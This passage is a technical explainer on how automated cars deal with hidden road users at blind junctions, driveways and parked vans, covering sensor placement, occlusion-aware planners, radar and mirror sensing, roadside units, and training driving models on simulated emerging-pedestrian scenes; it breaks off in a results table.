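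A 2 m sidewalk between the walls and the road would let the car get this view without entering the road, but it would put people on the sidewalk at risk. With the car's nose level with the walls, the roof sensor can detect someone walking half a meter from the wall only when they are about 1.6 m from the side of the car, roughly a second away. If cars are parked along the curb, the sensor has to get past them as well as the walls.

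A sensor in the bumper also has a drawback, because it sits low and its view will be blocked by a parked car or garden wall that a roof sensor could see over. Waymo uses both positions. *Introducing the 5th-generation Waymo Driver* (Waymo, 2020) describes short-range lidars at four points around the sides of the car, meant for tight gaps and blind spots on hills, and cameras that reduce the blind spots caused by parked cars. Waymo (2026) has since announced driverless service with a sixth generation of sensors, which also includes short-range lidars. According to CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), these lidars add precise distances to the camera images near pedestrians and opening car doors.

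The car can also see farther in one direction by moving sideways. If it shifts half a meter to the right in the alley, the roof sensor's view to the left grows from 4 m to 5 m, and its view to the right shrinks to 3 m. The shift is worthwhile in countries that drive on the right, because the nearest traffic comes from the left. *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles* (Narksri, 2022) describes a planner that chooses its position in the lane this way. In simulated junctions, turns and approaches to parked trucks, it usually discovered hidden vehicles earlier than a planner that did not adjust for the view.

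### Why a cautious car gets stuck

An automated car can get stuck permanently at a junction of two walled roads, each 5 m wide, if its planner always assumes that a fast vehicle is just out of view. The same deadlock can trap shuttle buses at blocked crosswalks. A car with a roof sensor, waiting at the corner, sees 5.6 m along the crossing road. A vehicle at the edge of that view, moving at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h, the local speed limit in the Nagoya study), would reach the middle of the junction in 0.7 seconds. The waiting car has to travel 9.5 m to clear the junction, which takes 2.5 seconds if it accelerates at 3 m/s². It therefore keeps waiting, but because waiting does not improve its view, the assumed vehicle is always 0.7 seconds away.

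Planners based on worst-case reachable sets can get stuck in the same way if they ignore what the car will see as it moves. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, parked trucks partly hid the oncoming lane at a T-junction. The comparison planner, which did not account for future views, always froze. The researchers' planner predicted that the car would see enough in time and went ahead.

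Such prediction does not help if the car must enter the path of traffic before it can see anything. People still pull out because they expect other drivers to notice them and react. Narksri and colleagues built the same assumption into their planner.

### What drivers did at blind junctions in Nagoya

The researchers recorded 18 people driving an instrumented Toyota Prius through a residential area of Nagoya. Five were driving instructors, four were 65 or older, and the other nine were ordinary drivers. The route had four blind junctions without traffic lights, two of which required a stop. The recordings cover 232 crossings.

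Most drivers approached at about 8 m/s, just under the limit, and slowed down before the junction, but some kept nearly the same speed. A clustering algorithm sorted the speed records into three groups, which the researchers labeled cruising, slowing down and yielding.

They turned these groups into a model of a hidden driver. The driver cruises at 8.3 m/s until the car waiting at the corner has been in view for 2.3 seconds, which allows for a slow reaction. The driver then yields if braking at no more than 1.5 m/s² is enough to stop before the junction, and otherwise slows down gently and crosses first. Stopping from 8.3 m/s at that rate takes 23 m, so a driver less than 23 m from the junction when the 2.3 seconds are up crosses first.

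The model must also calculate when the hidden driver can see the car. It uses the formula for the car's own view, with *z* measured from the front bumper instead of the sensor. When the bumper is level with the end of the wall, the hidden driver can in principle see it from any distance, while the car's roof sensor still sees only 5.6 m. The planner uses this difference.

### Tracking vehicles that may not exist

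The planner represents the possible hidden vehicles with a particle filter, a method that replaces one estimate with a large number of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a vehicle with a distance from the junction, a speed, an acceleration and a note of whether its driver has noticed the car. Every tenth of a second the software does the following:

1. It moves each particle along the road according to the model of the hidden driver.
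2. It compares each particle's position with the stretch of road the sensor can see. If the sensor detects nothing there, a particle in that stretch gets a low weight.
3. It draws a new set of particles at random, favoring those with high weights.

The car crosses if it can clear the junction before the earliest particle arrives, and otherwise brakes or waits. While it waits at the corner, particles that have had 2.3 seconds to react to it begin to brake, and those too close to stop pass through. After a few seconds, none of the rest would arrive in time to hit it. The car then pulls out, and the software deletes the particles in the newly visible stretch.

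The researchers tested this in simulation. The car started 50 m from the junction at 8.3 m/s and had 20 seconds to cross. The comparison planner assumed there was a hidden vehicle that would not slow down.

| Width of both roads | Sensor | Nagoya planner | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Roof | Stops, waits a few seconds, crosses | Stops and never crosses |
| 5 m | Front bumper | Slows to 1.8 m/s (4 mph), crosses | Not tested |
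| 15 m | Roof | Slows to 3.3 m/s (7 mph), crosses | Same |
| 15 m | Front bumper | Slows to 4.8 m/s (11 mph), crosses | Not tested |

On the wide roads, assuming that drivers react made no difference, because a car at the corner can already see 36 m. On the narrow roads, moving the sensor 2 m, from the roof to the bumper, removed the need to stop. This gain depends less on what hidden drivers do.

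The researchers also lowered the assumed accuracy of perception from 100 percent to 70 percent. At the narrow junction the car waited slightly longer, and at the wide one it slowed down more and set off later. The effect was small because particles in apparently empty stretches of road still lose weight quickly. With perfect perception, such a particle disappears at once. At 70 percent accuracy, its weight relative to a hidden particle's is multiplied by three sevenths at each step, so about 1 percent is left after half a second. Misses on a real street tend to come in runs, so the delay there could be longer, and a persistent miss could still lead the car to pull out in front of someone.

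### When the other driver does not react

The weak point is the assumption that hidden drivers will yield. The researchers proposed that drivers who notice a car will brake for it, but the recorded crossings do not establish this. Two of the four junctions required a stop, so many of the drivers counted as yielding were probably just obeying the stop line. The test also measured whether the car got across, not how often it would have hit a driver who failed to react.

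A driver may not react because a few centimeters of bumper beside a wall are easy to miss, especially at night. A driver with the right of way may also see the bumper but expect the car to stay put. The researchers suggest replacing the fixed rule with probabilities, such as a higher chance of yielding on a road with a stop line. Including a few particles that never yield would also make the planner more careful, but the deadlock would return if the software kept adding them at the edge of the view.

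A model by researchers at MIT and Toyota estimates whether an approaching driver has seen the car instead of assuming it. According to MIT News, the model calculates this probability from how many segments of road the driver has already passed through, and allows for distracted drivers who take longer to react. It also assigns a high probability of occlusion to road segments that the sensor can never see, which makes the car more likely to nudge forward.

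### Buying a view with exposure

Creeping means moving forward slowly to gain a view before committing to a maneuver, but it also exposes the car to traffic. The view improves slowly at first. In the 4 m alley, a car with a roof sensor sees 4 m when its nose is level with the walls, 6 m after creeping 1 m, and 10 m after 1.5 m. Another 40 cm extends the view to 42 m. Nearly all the improvement comes in that last stretch, when the nose is already in the path of passing cars.

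A car can pull out more safely if it pauses for about 2.5 seconds with its nose just showing before it creeps forward. In that time, a driver approaching at 30 mph who was within the 33 m needed to stop will have passed, and anyone farther away will have had the chance to see the car and stop. The remaining risk comes from drivers who do not look, and creeping slowly gives them more time to notice the car.

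An earlier version of the Nagoya planner does this. It stops at the stop line, waits until a hidden driver could have seen it for 1.2 seconds, and then creeps forward up to 6 m. At Narksri's settings, the car reaches only about 1.4 m/s (3 mph) and takes around eight seconds to cover the full 6 m. He compared it with a driving instructor who had more than 15 years' experience and crossed each of two blind junctions eight times. The planner ran in simulation on laser scans recorded during the instructor's drives. The planner and the instructor both paused at the line, crept out and then accelerated. Without the estimate of what hidden drivers could see, the simulated car never left the line.

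Narksri chose the 6 m limit by hand to leave room for other vehicles to pass, and notes that the best value may differ between junctions. On a 5 m road with walls at its edge, a car that crept 6 m past the corner would block the whole road.

### What Waymo and Tesla document

Developers describe creeping in patents and release notes, usually without giving numbers. In *Handling sensor occlusions for autonomous vehicles*, a Waymo patent, Luders, Furman and Fairfield (2018) place a hypothetical vehicle just beyond sensor range in each lane the car must cross. The hypothetical vehicle's speed can be set at the speed limit plus some percentage. If the car cannot cross before that vehicle would arrive, it may turn slightly, turn a sensor, or move a little way into the maneuver to see better. A visible stopped vehicle can limit how soon anything behind it could arrive, which spares the car some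 needless waiting. The system that Bardapurkar and colleagues patented for Argo AI caps the car's speed between the stop line and the intersection.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is driver-assistance software that a person must supervise. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022) lists "creeping for visibility" at any intersection where something might cross the car's path, with or without a sign or signal. In the same notes, Tesla promises smoother stops when the car is guarding against hidden objects. Electrek had found both lines in leaked notes for an earlier version. The notes show that Tesla had built the behavior by 2022, but not how far the cars crept or how often they misjudged a gap. In more recent notes, Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, Tesla claims in general terms that the software handles unprotected turns better.

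### Driving past a hidden driveway

The car on the road has more options than the car pulling out, since it can slow down or move over before it reaches the driveway. In the United States, yellow "Hidden Driveway" signs mark places where a vehicle may enter from out of view. A driver who sees the sign can't tell from it whether a vehicle is about to enter, but can take the same precautions as when passing a parked truck.

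A short calculation gives the value of that warning. Suppose a car backing out becomes visible *T* seconds before it reaches the path of the passing car. The passing car's front will avoid it if the car can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that time. With a reaction delay *t* and braking at *a*, the highest speed that ensures this is

v = 2a·(T − t)

If a car backs out at 1.5 m/s and starts 2 m from the passing car's path, *T* is 1.3 seconds. An unprepared driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has no safe speed, because the backing car reaches that path before the driver brakes. A driver who has seen the sign and reacts in 0.7 seconds is safe up to about 20 mph, and an automated car with a 0.3-second delay is safe up to about 32 mph. These figures ignore the chance that the emerging car hits the side of the passing one.

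A child on a bicycle moving at 4 m/s covers the 2 m in half a second, and the automated car's limit falls to 6 mph. Moving over by another meter raises the limit to 14 mph. An automated car can therefore pass most driveways at normal speed if only cars come out of them, but not if children on bicycles do.

Waymo (2021) writes in *The Waymo Driver Handbook* that its car "does not outdrive what it can see" and slows down for a blind curve on a narrow country road. A hidden driveway is a less obvious case, because the lane ahead is in full view and only the driveway beside it is hidden.

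### Putting driveways on the map

If a map included every blind driveway, the car would not need a sign to warn of them. Waymo's published lists of mapped features do not include driveways. Its safety report (2020) lists curbs, sidewalks, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs, and Luders and colleagues add buildings and vegetation. Both lists are open-ended, so the maps may include driveways anyway, and a detailed record of the curb would show where it drops to let cars across.

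Mapmakers have little reason to add driveways, since nearly every house has one and a robotaxi rarely needs to drive into one. Even a map that includes a driveway may not show that a hedge hides it, and that information can go out of date as the hedge grows, loses its leaves or gets trimmed.

A fleet could collect both facts as it drives. Ferguson, Fairfield and Templeton (2014) describe a map that scores how well a car can see an intersection's features from each position in each lane, in *Positioning vehicles to improve quality of observations at intersections*, a Google patent from before Waymo became a separate company. The scores can vary with the time of day, and a server can compute them in advance and share them with many cars. The patent covers traffic lights and cross streets, but the same kind of score would suit driveways. Narksri calculates a similar measure, the visible share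 of the relevant road, from a stored three-dimensional map, and has mapped it for a residential area and a hill near his university.

Waiting to see someone use each driveway would be slow. Suppose a household drives in or out four times a day and each trip is visible from the road for ten seconds. A passing car then has about one chance in 2,000 of seeing a trip, and a fleet that passes 20 times a day would need more than three months on average to see one. It is quicker to record physical signs, such as a dropped curb, a gap in the hedge or a parked car behind it. The car would still have to check the hedge, since the stored score may date from winter, when the hedge was thinner.

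### Drawing the map while driving

Some cars estimate the road layout from their sensors as they drive, so they can notice things that no map contains. But at a blind driveway, obstructions hide part of the road from the sensors, and a car without a stored map would have to guess the layout there. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) estimated how much of the road was visible at 40 real intersections in a seven-and-a-half-minute KITTI recording. On average, visibility fell to 50 percent at the worst point of the approach.

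Tesla has worked on such guesses for years. CleanTechnica (2022) reported that version 10.11 of Tesla's software replaced a dense grid of points with a network that predicts lanes point by point and connects them, and that it handled right of way better when the map was wrong. According to Tesla North, version 10.69 cut the position error by 34 percent for lanes relevant to the car and by 21 percent for crossing lanes. The release notes don't include the size of the original error. The percentages are averages over both visible and hidden lanes, and they don't cover curbs or crosswalks.

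Hidden lanes are also easier to predict than hidden driveways. A lane that disappears behind a truck almost always continues on the other side, but the visible part of a curb doesn't show whether there is a driveway behind the next hedge. A network trained to draw the most likely road will usually draw an unbroken curb there. If it marked the hidden stretch as unknown instead, the planner could assume a cyclist might be there and move the car over.

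## Sensing around corners with mirrors, roadside sensors and radar

A car that slows for a possible cyclist behind every hedge loses a little time at each one, though there is almost never a cyclist there. If it could detect hidden cyclists, it would have to slow down only when one was coming. Light and radio waves can get around a hedge by bouncing off another surface, and a sensor with a better view can radio what it detects to the car. Each method depends on something outside the car, such as a reflecting surface in the right place, equipment at the site or other vehicles with radios.

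### Reading a roadside mirror

Road authorities and householders put up convex mirrors at blind corners so that drivers can check for traffic. *Autonomous vehicle operation at blind intersections* (Prokhorov, 2018), a Toyota patent, describes a way for an automated car to use them. The software works out which area is hidden from the camera, searches the image for a surface that reflects part of that area, and checks the reflection for vehicles and people. If the camera has no direct view of one, the software tracks it in the reflection, predicts its movement from successive positions, and can change the car's course or speed. The reflecting surface can also be a building's facade or the polished paint of another car. Toyota filed the patent in 2014, and it describes no tests.

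One difficulty is that a convex mirror makes everything look small and far away. If the camera is *c* meters from the mirror, the hidden car is *s* meters from it, and the mirror's focal length is *f*, the hidden car looks as small as one seen directly at a distance of

L = c + s + c·s/f

Suppose a convex mirror has a focal length *f* of 1.5 m. If the camera is 10 m from the mirror and the hidden car is 20 m from it, the car looks as small as one seen directly from a distance *L* of 163 m. If the camera is 5 m from the mirror and the car is 10 m from it, *L* is 48 m. A detector therefore has to recognize a nearby car from very few pixels, and a child from even fewer.

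Working out where the hidden car is also requires the mirror's angle and curvature. If the mirror turns by one degree, the reflected line of sight turns by two degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an object 20 m away by 0.7 m. This error matters little if the car only needs to know whether something is coming. *Towards Reflected Object Detection* (2024) cites a 2022 study of a planner that takes traffic mirrors into account and another study on predicting collisions from mirrors at blind intersections.

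### Bouncing radar off a parked car

Metal and many walls reflect radar much as a mirror reflects light. A signal can pass the corner of one parked car, bounce off the next one into the gap between them, hit a person there and return the same way. The radar measures the length of this path correctly but calculates the person's position as if the path were straight, so the person appears to be inside the second car.

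To correct this, the software needs the position of the reflecting surface. Suppose the back of the second car is 8 m ahead and the echo seems to come from 9.5 m ahead. The person is as far in front of the surface as the echo appears to be behind it, which is 1.5 m, so they are 6.5 m ahead. Their sideways position needs no correction.

*Seeing Around Street Corners* (2020) used parked cars and house facades as reflectors for a car's radar. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) finds the reflecting surface without a map, which matters because parked cars come and go. A camera detects the parked cars and gives a rough distance to each. Software then shifts each car's outline to fit the radar echoes from stationary objects and averages the result over five frames. To locate a moving object, the software traces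 its echo back and reflects the path wherever it meets a car.

The researchers tested the method on a purpose-built outdoor site at full scale, with two parked cars and a test car that stood still.

| Scene | Located before any part was in view | Distance ahead | Frames located correctly | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian comes out of the gap | 1.4 s | 6.9 m | 90% | 0.38 m |
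| Two come out, one after the other | 0.5 s and 0.7 s | 6.0 m | 89% | 0.31 m |
| One comes out while another walks in plain view | 1.0 s | 6.5 m | 81% | 0.58 m |

The running child in the earlier examples takes half a second to get from the van's edge to the car's path, so even the shortest of these warnings would help a great deal. But the standard for a correct frame was loose. An estimated position counted as correct if a 1.7 m box around it overlapped the box around the true position by a fifth, which allows an error of up to 1.1 m. The average errors include only the frames that met this standard.

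The radar's range of 6 to 7 m also limits the benefit. A car with a 0.3-second delay can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 16 to 18 mph, which is slower than most traffic. The range depends on the gap between the parked cars, because the nearer car blocks the radar until the test car is close.

The same group has since tried a related method from a moving car, on an outdoor site with T-junctions and roads 5.5 m wide. In *Reflection-Aware Reasoning for Non-Line-of-Sight Pedestrian Localization*, Park, Jeon and Kim report that the car averaged 10.8 km/h (7 mph) and reached at most 22 km/h (14 mph). At 7 mph, a car that reacts quickly can stop for the running child without radar.

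If the radar detects nobody, the planner still can't treat the gap as empty. Suppose one van in 1,000 hides a child about to run out, and the radar detects nine in ten of those children. When it detects nobody, the chance that a child is there falls to about one in 10,000. Kim's team did not measure the share of hidden people the radar detects, since their percentages count only frames after the first detection. The method also treats echoes from stationary objects as part of the surroundings, so it would miss a child standing still behind the van. People in plain view also interfered by blocking the signal or creating false echoes.

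### Longer range and better accuracy

Radar does much better indoors. Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026), in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, tracked a hidden robot with an average error of 9 cm. Their radar stood still in front of a sheet of drywall, the robot stayed mostly within a 1.5 m by 1.5 m area, and they trained the network on recordings from the same setup. A car has none of these advantages, because the reflecting surface changes as it drives.

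*X-band Radar Non-Line-of-Sight Imaging* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on range. A wall reflects radar like a mirror only if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. Car radars work at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so rough walls scatter much of the signal. The researchers built a 10 GHz radar, which has a wavelength of 3 cm, and detected hidden cars 40 m away by bouncing the signal off a wall. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in about 3 seconds, which would be useful warning for someone pulling out of an alley.

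The radar's longer wavelength makes its picture blurrier. It can separate objects only if they are at least about 4 degrees apart, or nearly 3 m at that distance. On 122 recordings from 15 outdoor scenes, the reconstruction of hidden objects scored 0.20, where 1 means finding everything and adding nothing false, compared with 0.45 in simulation. Someone leaving an alley would also need a suitable wall across the street, because an open field or a hedge would reflect little or nothing back.

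### What a roadside sensor sends

A lidar or camera on a pole can detect objects in the space that a parked van hides from the road. In one arrangement, the roadside unit sends nearby cars the objects it has detected and their positions, and each car plans for itself. In another, the unit also decides what the cars should do.

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a university campus in Tokyo. A roadside lidar unit monitored an intersection with a blind corner, and the test car sent the unit its position, speed and sensor data over Wi-Fi. When the car came within 25 m, it handed control to the unit. The unit took about 29 milliseconds to process its lidar data, 42 to decide and 8.5 to send a command, and the car took about 100 more to respond, or 0.18 seconds in total.

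When pedestrians entered the blind area, the car controlled by the unit stopped 8.5 m short of them on average. A car that received the unit's detections but did its own planning stopped 3.2 m short. Both had the extra view, so the trial measures the benefit of central control, not of seeing around the corner. In each run, one car was real and the unit simulated the other.

A roadside unit covers only what its sensors point at. In simulated crash tests with turning cars and cyclists, *CarlaNCAP* (2025) found that single units prevented between 0 and 25 percent of collisions, while the car's own sensors prevented 33 percent. The units' cameras faced the center of the intersection and the roads leading into it, and the relevant traffic came from outside their main view. In a scenario where a cyclist crosses the car's path, all the units together prevented up to about 95 percent of collisions.

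### The effect of delay and position error

A running child will have moved by the time the car receives a message from the sensor. At 2.8 m/s, a child covers 0.56 m in 0.2 seconds, more than a third of the 1.5 m between the van's edge and the car's path. If the message includes the child's speed and the time of measurement, the car can estimate the child's current position. The estimate will be wrong if the child was standing still when the sensor took the measurement and started running just afterward.

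Position errors add to this. A sending car whose heading is wrong by one degree misplaces a child 30 m away by half a meter. The table gives the highest speed at which the car's front would never hit the child. It uses the formula from the hidden driveway, v = 2a(T − t), with braking at 7 m/s² and the car's own 0.3-second delay, and assumes that the child is already running when the roadside unit detects them.

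| Child's distance from the car's path when detected | Instant, exact message | 0.2 s delay | 0.2 s delay and 0.5 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m | 22 mph | 16 mph | 10 mph |
| 5.6 m | 53 mph | 47 mph | 41 mph |

A car whose own sensors detect the child only at the van's edge could go no faster than 7 mph. Each 0.2 seconds of delay lowers the safe speed by about 6 mph at any distance, so a late message is much more useful if the roadside unit spotted the child early. The unit can't give early warning of a child who was standing just behind the van and suddenly runs.

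A delay of 0.2 seconds is on the cautious side. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) reports typical measured delays of 35 milliseconds to process a camera image, 12 to send the result to a server and 8 to pass it on to roadside and vehicle units. The paper's node sent at most ten messages a second, which can add another 100 milliseconds. It also held back repeated reports for 3 to 5 seconds, which suits traffic enforcement but would be useless for following a running child.

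Some research, such as *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026), assumes that messages arrive instantly. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested delay and position errors in simulation. Delay mostly made cars miss objects, position errors mostly made them put objects in the wrong place, and both led to more traffic violations. In one scene, the car detected a hidden pedestrian crossing the road early and yielded when communication was normal. The study presents this scene as an example of a collision that disturbed communication can cause.

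### Partners on real roads

Shared data improves detection in recordings of real traffic. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. On DAIR-V2X, a collection of recordings from real intersections, adding one roadside unit raised a car's score for detecting other cars from 68.5 to 75.6. On V2X-Real, which has several vehicles and roadside units, published scores rise from 21.2 for one vehicle to 35.8 with sharing. Pedestrians remain the hardest to detect. In the paper's own run on V2X-Real with sharing, the system scored 64.8 for vehicles and 23.4 for pedestrians.

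The benefit of sharing depends on having a partner in range. Even in V2X-Real, a dataset recorded to study sharing, 27 percent of the frames in one part had no partner within 70 m, and only 43 percent had a roadside unit. In another part, almost every frame had one. Partners are much rarer on ordinary roads. Zhao and his co-authors cite a measurement on a long real corridor where about 6 percent of vehicles were connected. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five nearby cars can share data is about 27 percent, and that car must also have a view of the hidden spot.

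In the Santa Monica crash, a camera on the back of the Suburban, or on the front of the girl's own car, would have had a direct view of the gap she ran through. If either car had been monitoring the gap and had a radio compatible with the Waymo's, it could have warned the Waymo before she came into view.

### Why intersections come first

American policy steers equipment toward major roads and traffic signals. *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the U.S. Department of Transportation's deployment plan, sets 2028 targets of equipping 20 percent of the National Highway System and 25 percent of signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. A traffic signal already has power, a pole and a public owner, and thousands of road users pass it every day.

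A $60 million federal program is paying for deployments in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Maricopa County, Arizona, is equipping 750 signalized intersections but only about 400 vehicles, including emergency vehicles, trucks and buses, according to *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a page from the industry association ITS America. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas and Utah demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, with Arizona to follow later in the year. Both demonstrations covered protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and included vehicles with radios built in by their manufacturers. In Texas, the system kept detecting them in a downpour that almost hid the traffic signals from drivers, though USDOT gives no detection rates.

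Radio rules have slowed the deployment of roadside units that communicate with cars. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* explains that cars and roadside units need a common standard because a car from any manufacturer has to work with equipment in any state. The United States spent two decades on a standard called DSRC, but its deployment was "extremely sparse", according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). The commission, which regulates radio, now reserves the band from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz for connected vehicles and allows only C-V2X there, a newer standard developed from mobile phone technology. Roadside units that still use DSRC lose their authorization on December 14, 2026.

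None of these methods suits a private driveway. A roadside unit there would serve one household's few daily trips, while the same unit at a busy intersection would serve thousands of people. Radar needs a surface to reflect its signal around the corner, which a hedge doesn't provide. A mirror is cheap, but it usually has to stand across the street on someone else's land.

Radios in cars would suit driveways better, because a car backing out could broadcast its position even if a hedge hid it from sensors. But if 6 percent of cars have such radios, most cars backing out would send no signal, and a child on a bicycle would usually have no radio either.

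## Training a driving model to slow down for pedestrians it cannot see

A network trained to copy human drivers learns little caution beside a parked van, because drivers usually keep going there.

End-to-end driving models learn mostly by copying recorded drivers, which engineers call imitation learning. Besides sensor data, they often receive the car's speed and a route instruction. The network outputs a path, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds, and training adjusts the network until its paths are close to those the drivers took.

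Developers build a vision-language-action (VLA) model by taking a network that can already describe pictures and answer questions about them and training it to drive. Many of these models write a short reason before they produce a path. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model writes a correct reason for waiting at an all-way stop and lets the vehicles that entered before it go first. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues write in *VLADriveBench* (2026) that written reasoning promises to help a model in unfamiliar situations and to let people read why it acted.

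A model that has learned from text that children run out from behind vans might slow down beside a van, even if its driving data includes no such case. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, in scenes of this kind. Around the moment a pedestrian emerged, 74 percent of AutoVLA's planned paths and 61 percent of ReCogDrive's would have hit them. The researchers expected low scores because such scenes were missing from the models' recorded driving data, and they then trained the models to do better.

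### Why copying drivers teaches little caution

Recorded driving contains very few cases of pedestrians stepping out from behind an obstruction. Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving deliberately focuses on rare critical events, which make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving, according to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025).

Models also have trouble learning caution from recorded driving. Suppose nine drivers in ten pass a certain kind of van at 25 mph and the tenth slows to 15. If training penalizes the squared difference from the recorded speed, the model's best prediction is the average, 24 mph, which is too fast to be a precaution. A model that generates varied paths could instead reproduce the mixture, but it would slow down only one time in ten.

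The picture given to the model does not show why the tenth driver slowed. That driver may have watched a child walk behind the van ten seconds earlier, but the oldest image AutoVLA receives is 1.5 seconds old, and ReCogDrive receives only the current one.

Simulators can supply the missing examples of pedestrians emerging from hidden places, but the usual training method creates a new problem. Researchers write a program, called the expert, that drives using every road user's exact position from the simulator, including people hidden from the car's sensors. The model then learns to copy the expert from sensor data alone, an approach known as "learning by cheating".

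Suppose two streets look identical, each with a parked van, but a child is behind only one of the vans. The expert always has the pedestrians' positions, so it brakes for the child before any camera could detect them and passes the other van at full speed. The learner is trained on the same picture with opposite actions, so the best it can do is brake slightly on both streets. The expert never demonstrates slowing down in case someone is there.

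Nguyen and Fauth's team removed road users outside the learner's camera view from the inputs of a widely used expert. They also made the expert brake for nearby visible hazards without relying on exact speeds, and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the original expert and from the modified one.

On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 simulated routes of about 2 km, the average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On Bench2Drive, whose 220 routes are about 150 m long, the score rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The new expert drove no better than the old one, so the gain came from giving the learner examples it could follow.

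The researchers made these changes together, so the gain does not measure the effect of hidden road users alone. The changes also remove a bad lesson without teaching the model to slow down where a pedestrian may be hidden. An expert that does not know about the child will pass the van at normal speed and brake when the child appears, unless someone programs it to slow down for the van.

### Turning failures into new scenes

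Luo and his colleagues programmed their expert to do that. They first rebuilt 140 street scenes from nuScenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small colored blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. They then added to each scene a parked vehicle near the curb and a pedestrian who starts at the vehicle's far end and walks or runs straight across the road.

The expert follows the recorded route. It brakes at 2 m/s² to reach 4 m/s (9 mph) before its front bumper is level with the near end of the parked vehicle, then holds that speed. When the pedestrian comes into view, it waits half a second, as a reaction delay, then brakes to stop 1 m short.

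The researchers set the difficulty of a scene by *d*, the time in seconds that a car at 4 m/s would need to reach the crossing point when the pedestrian first becomes visible. The car has 4*d* meters in all. It uses 2 m during the reaction delay and must keep 1 m as a margin, and stopping from 4 m/s at a deceleration *a* takes 8/*a* meters. The braking it needs is therefore

a = 8 / (4d − 3)

The scenes range from 2 seconds of warning, where 1.6 m/s² is enough, down to 1.1 seconds, which takes 5.7 m/s².

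Training runs in rounds. The first adds 500 new scenes, spread evenly over four levels of difficulty. The researchers then test the model on a fixed set of 200 other scenes and record how often it fails at each level. These failure rates, which they call a failure map, determine how many of the next 400 scenes come from each level. If the model failed in 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of scenes at the four levels, the next round would contain 160, 120, 80 and 40 new scenes.

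Four fifths of the training examples were still ordinary recorded driving. ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving rose by 5 percent with these examples and by 41 percent without them.

The failure map helped, though perhaps not by much. With equal training, ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path 75.1 percent of the time using the full method, compared with 69.1 percent when new scenes were spread evenly over the four levels and 72.3 percent when training kept using the first failure map. The 95 percent confidence interval for the full method is 71.5 to 78.7 percent, so its lead over training with only the first map could be chance.

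### Why each scene has a twin

Every scene with a pedestrian is paired with a control scene that has the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. In the control, the expert approaches the same way, slows to 4 m/s, continues past the crossing point at that speed and then accelerates. Until the pedestrian appears, the images and the correct paths are identical in both scenes. The model therefore learns to slow down for the parked vehicle, which it can see, and to stop only for a person.

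When ReCogDrive was trained without the controls, it learned to brake at parked vehicles, and its plans hardly changed when a pedestrian appeared. Its collision-free share rose from 75.1 to 94.4 percent, but when nobody was there, its planned paths covered only 22 percent of the distance the expert drove, compared with 67 percent for the version trained with controls.

The pairs compare the model with an expert that also slows to 4 m/s, so they don't count the slowdown itself as lost progress. A car cruising at 25 mph would lose a little over four seconds at each van if it followed the expert's speeds and held 4 m/s for 10 m. The expert also slows for every vehicle the researchers insert, however unlikely it is to hide someone. This teaches the model a habit of slowing, whereas a learned risk map would rate some stretches of road as more dangerous than others.

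### Fewer collisions, mostly from slowing early

The final test used 200 pairs from 20 streets that the researchers had not used in any training decision. The pedestrians were adults in 160 pairs and children in 40. At least half of the pedestrians moved at 2.8 m/s, the speed of the running child in earlier examples. Luo's team does not give separate results for children.

This test was open-loop, meaning the expert drove and the researchers asked the model at fixed moments which path it would take. They also tested LAW, an end-to-end model that does not use language. The table compares each model before training and after five rounds.

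| Model | Paths that avoid the pedestrian | Slows before the parked vehicle | Brakes more once the pedestrian appears | Progress when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% → 58% | 10% → 58% | 9% → 12% | 75% → 91% |
| ReCogDrive | 39% → 77% | 30% → 63% | 5% → 19% | 88% → 73% |
| LAW | 97% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 4% → 55% | 11% → 87% |

LAW's high starting score is misleading because the untrained model barely moved. The two VLA models improved mainly by slowing before they reached the parked vehicle. Their response to the pedestrian remained weak, which matters when the pedestrian appears very close. ReCogDrive's gain came with slower driving past vans that had no pedestrian behind them, while AutoVLA made more progress along its route than before.

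A good planned path does not guarantee good driving, because a car that drives itself also has to cope with the results of its own errors. In closed-loop tests, the model controlled the simulated car and replanned every half second. AutoVLA did much worse after the open-loop training than before it. The researchers then ran two rounds of closed-loop training, in which the model drove and the expert supplied the correct path from wherever the model had ended up. These are the results for the two VLA models over 163 pairs:

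| Model and stage | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 36% | 60% | 95% |
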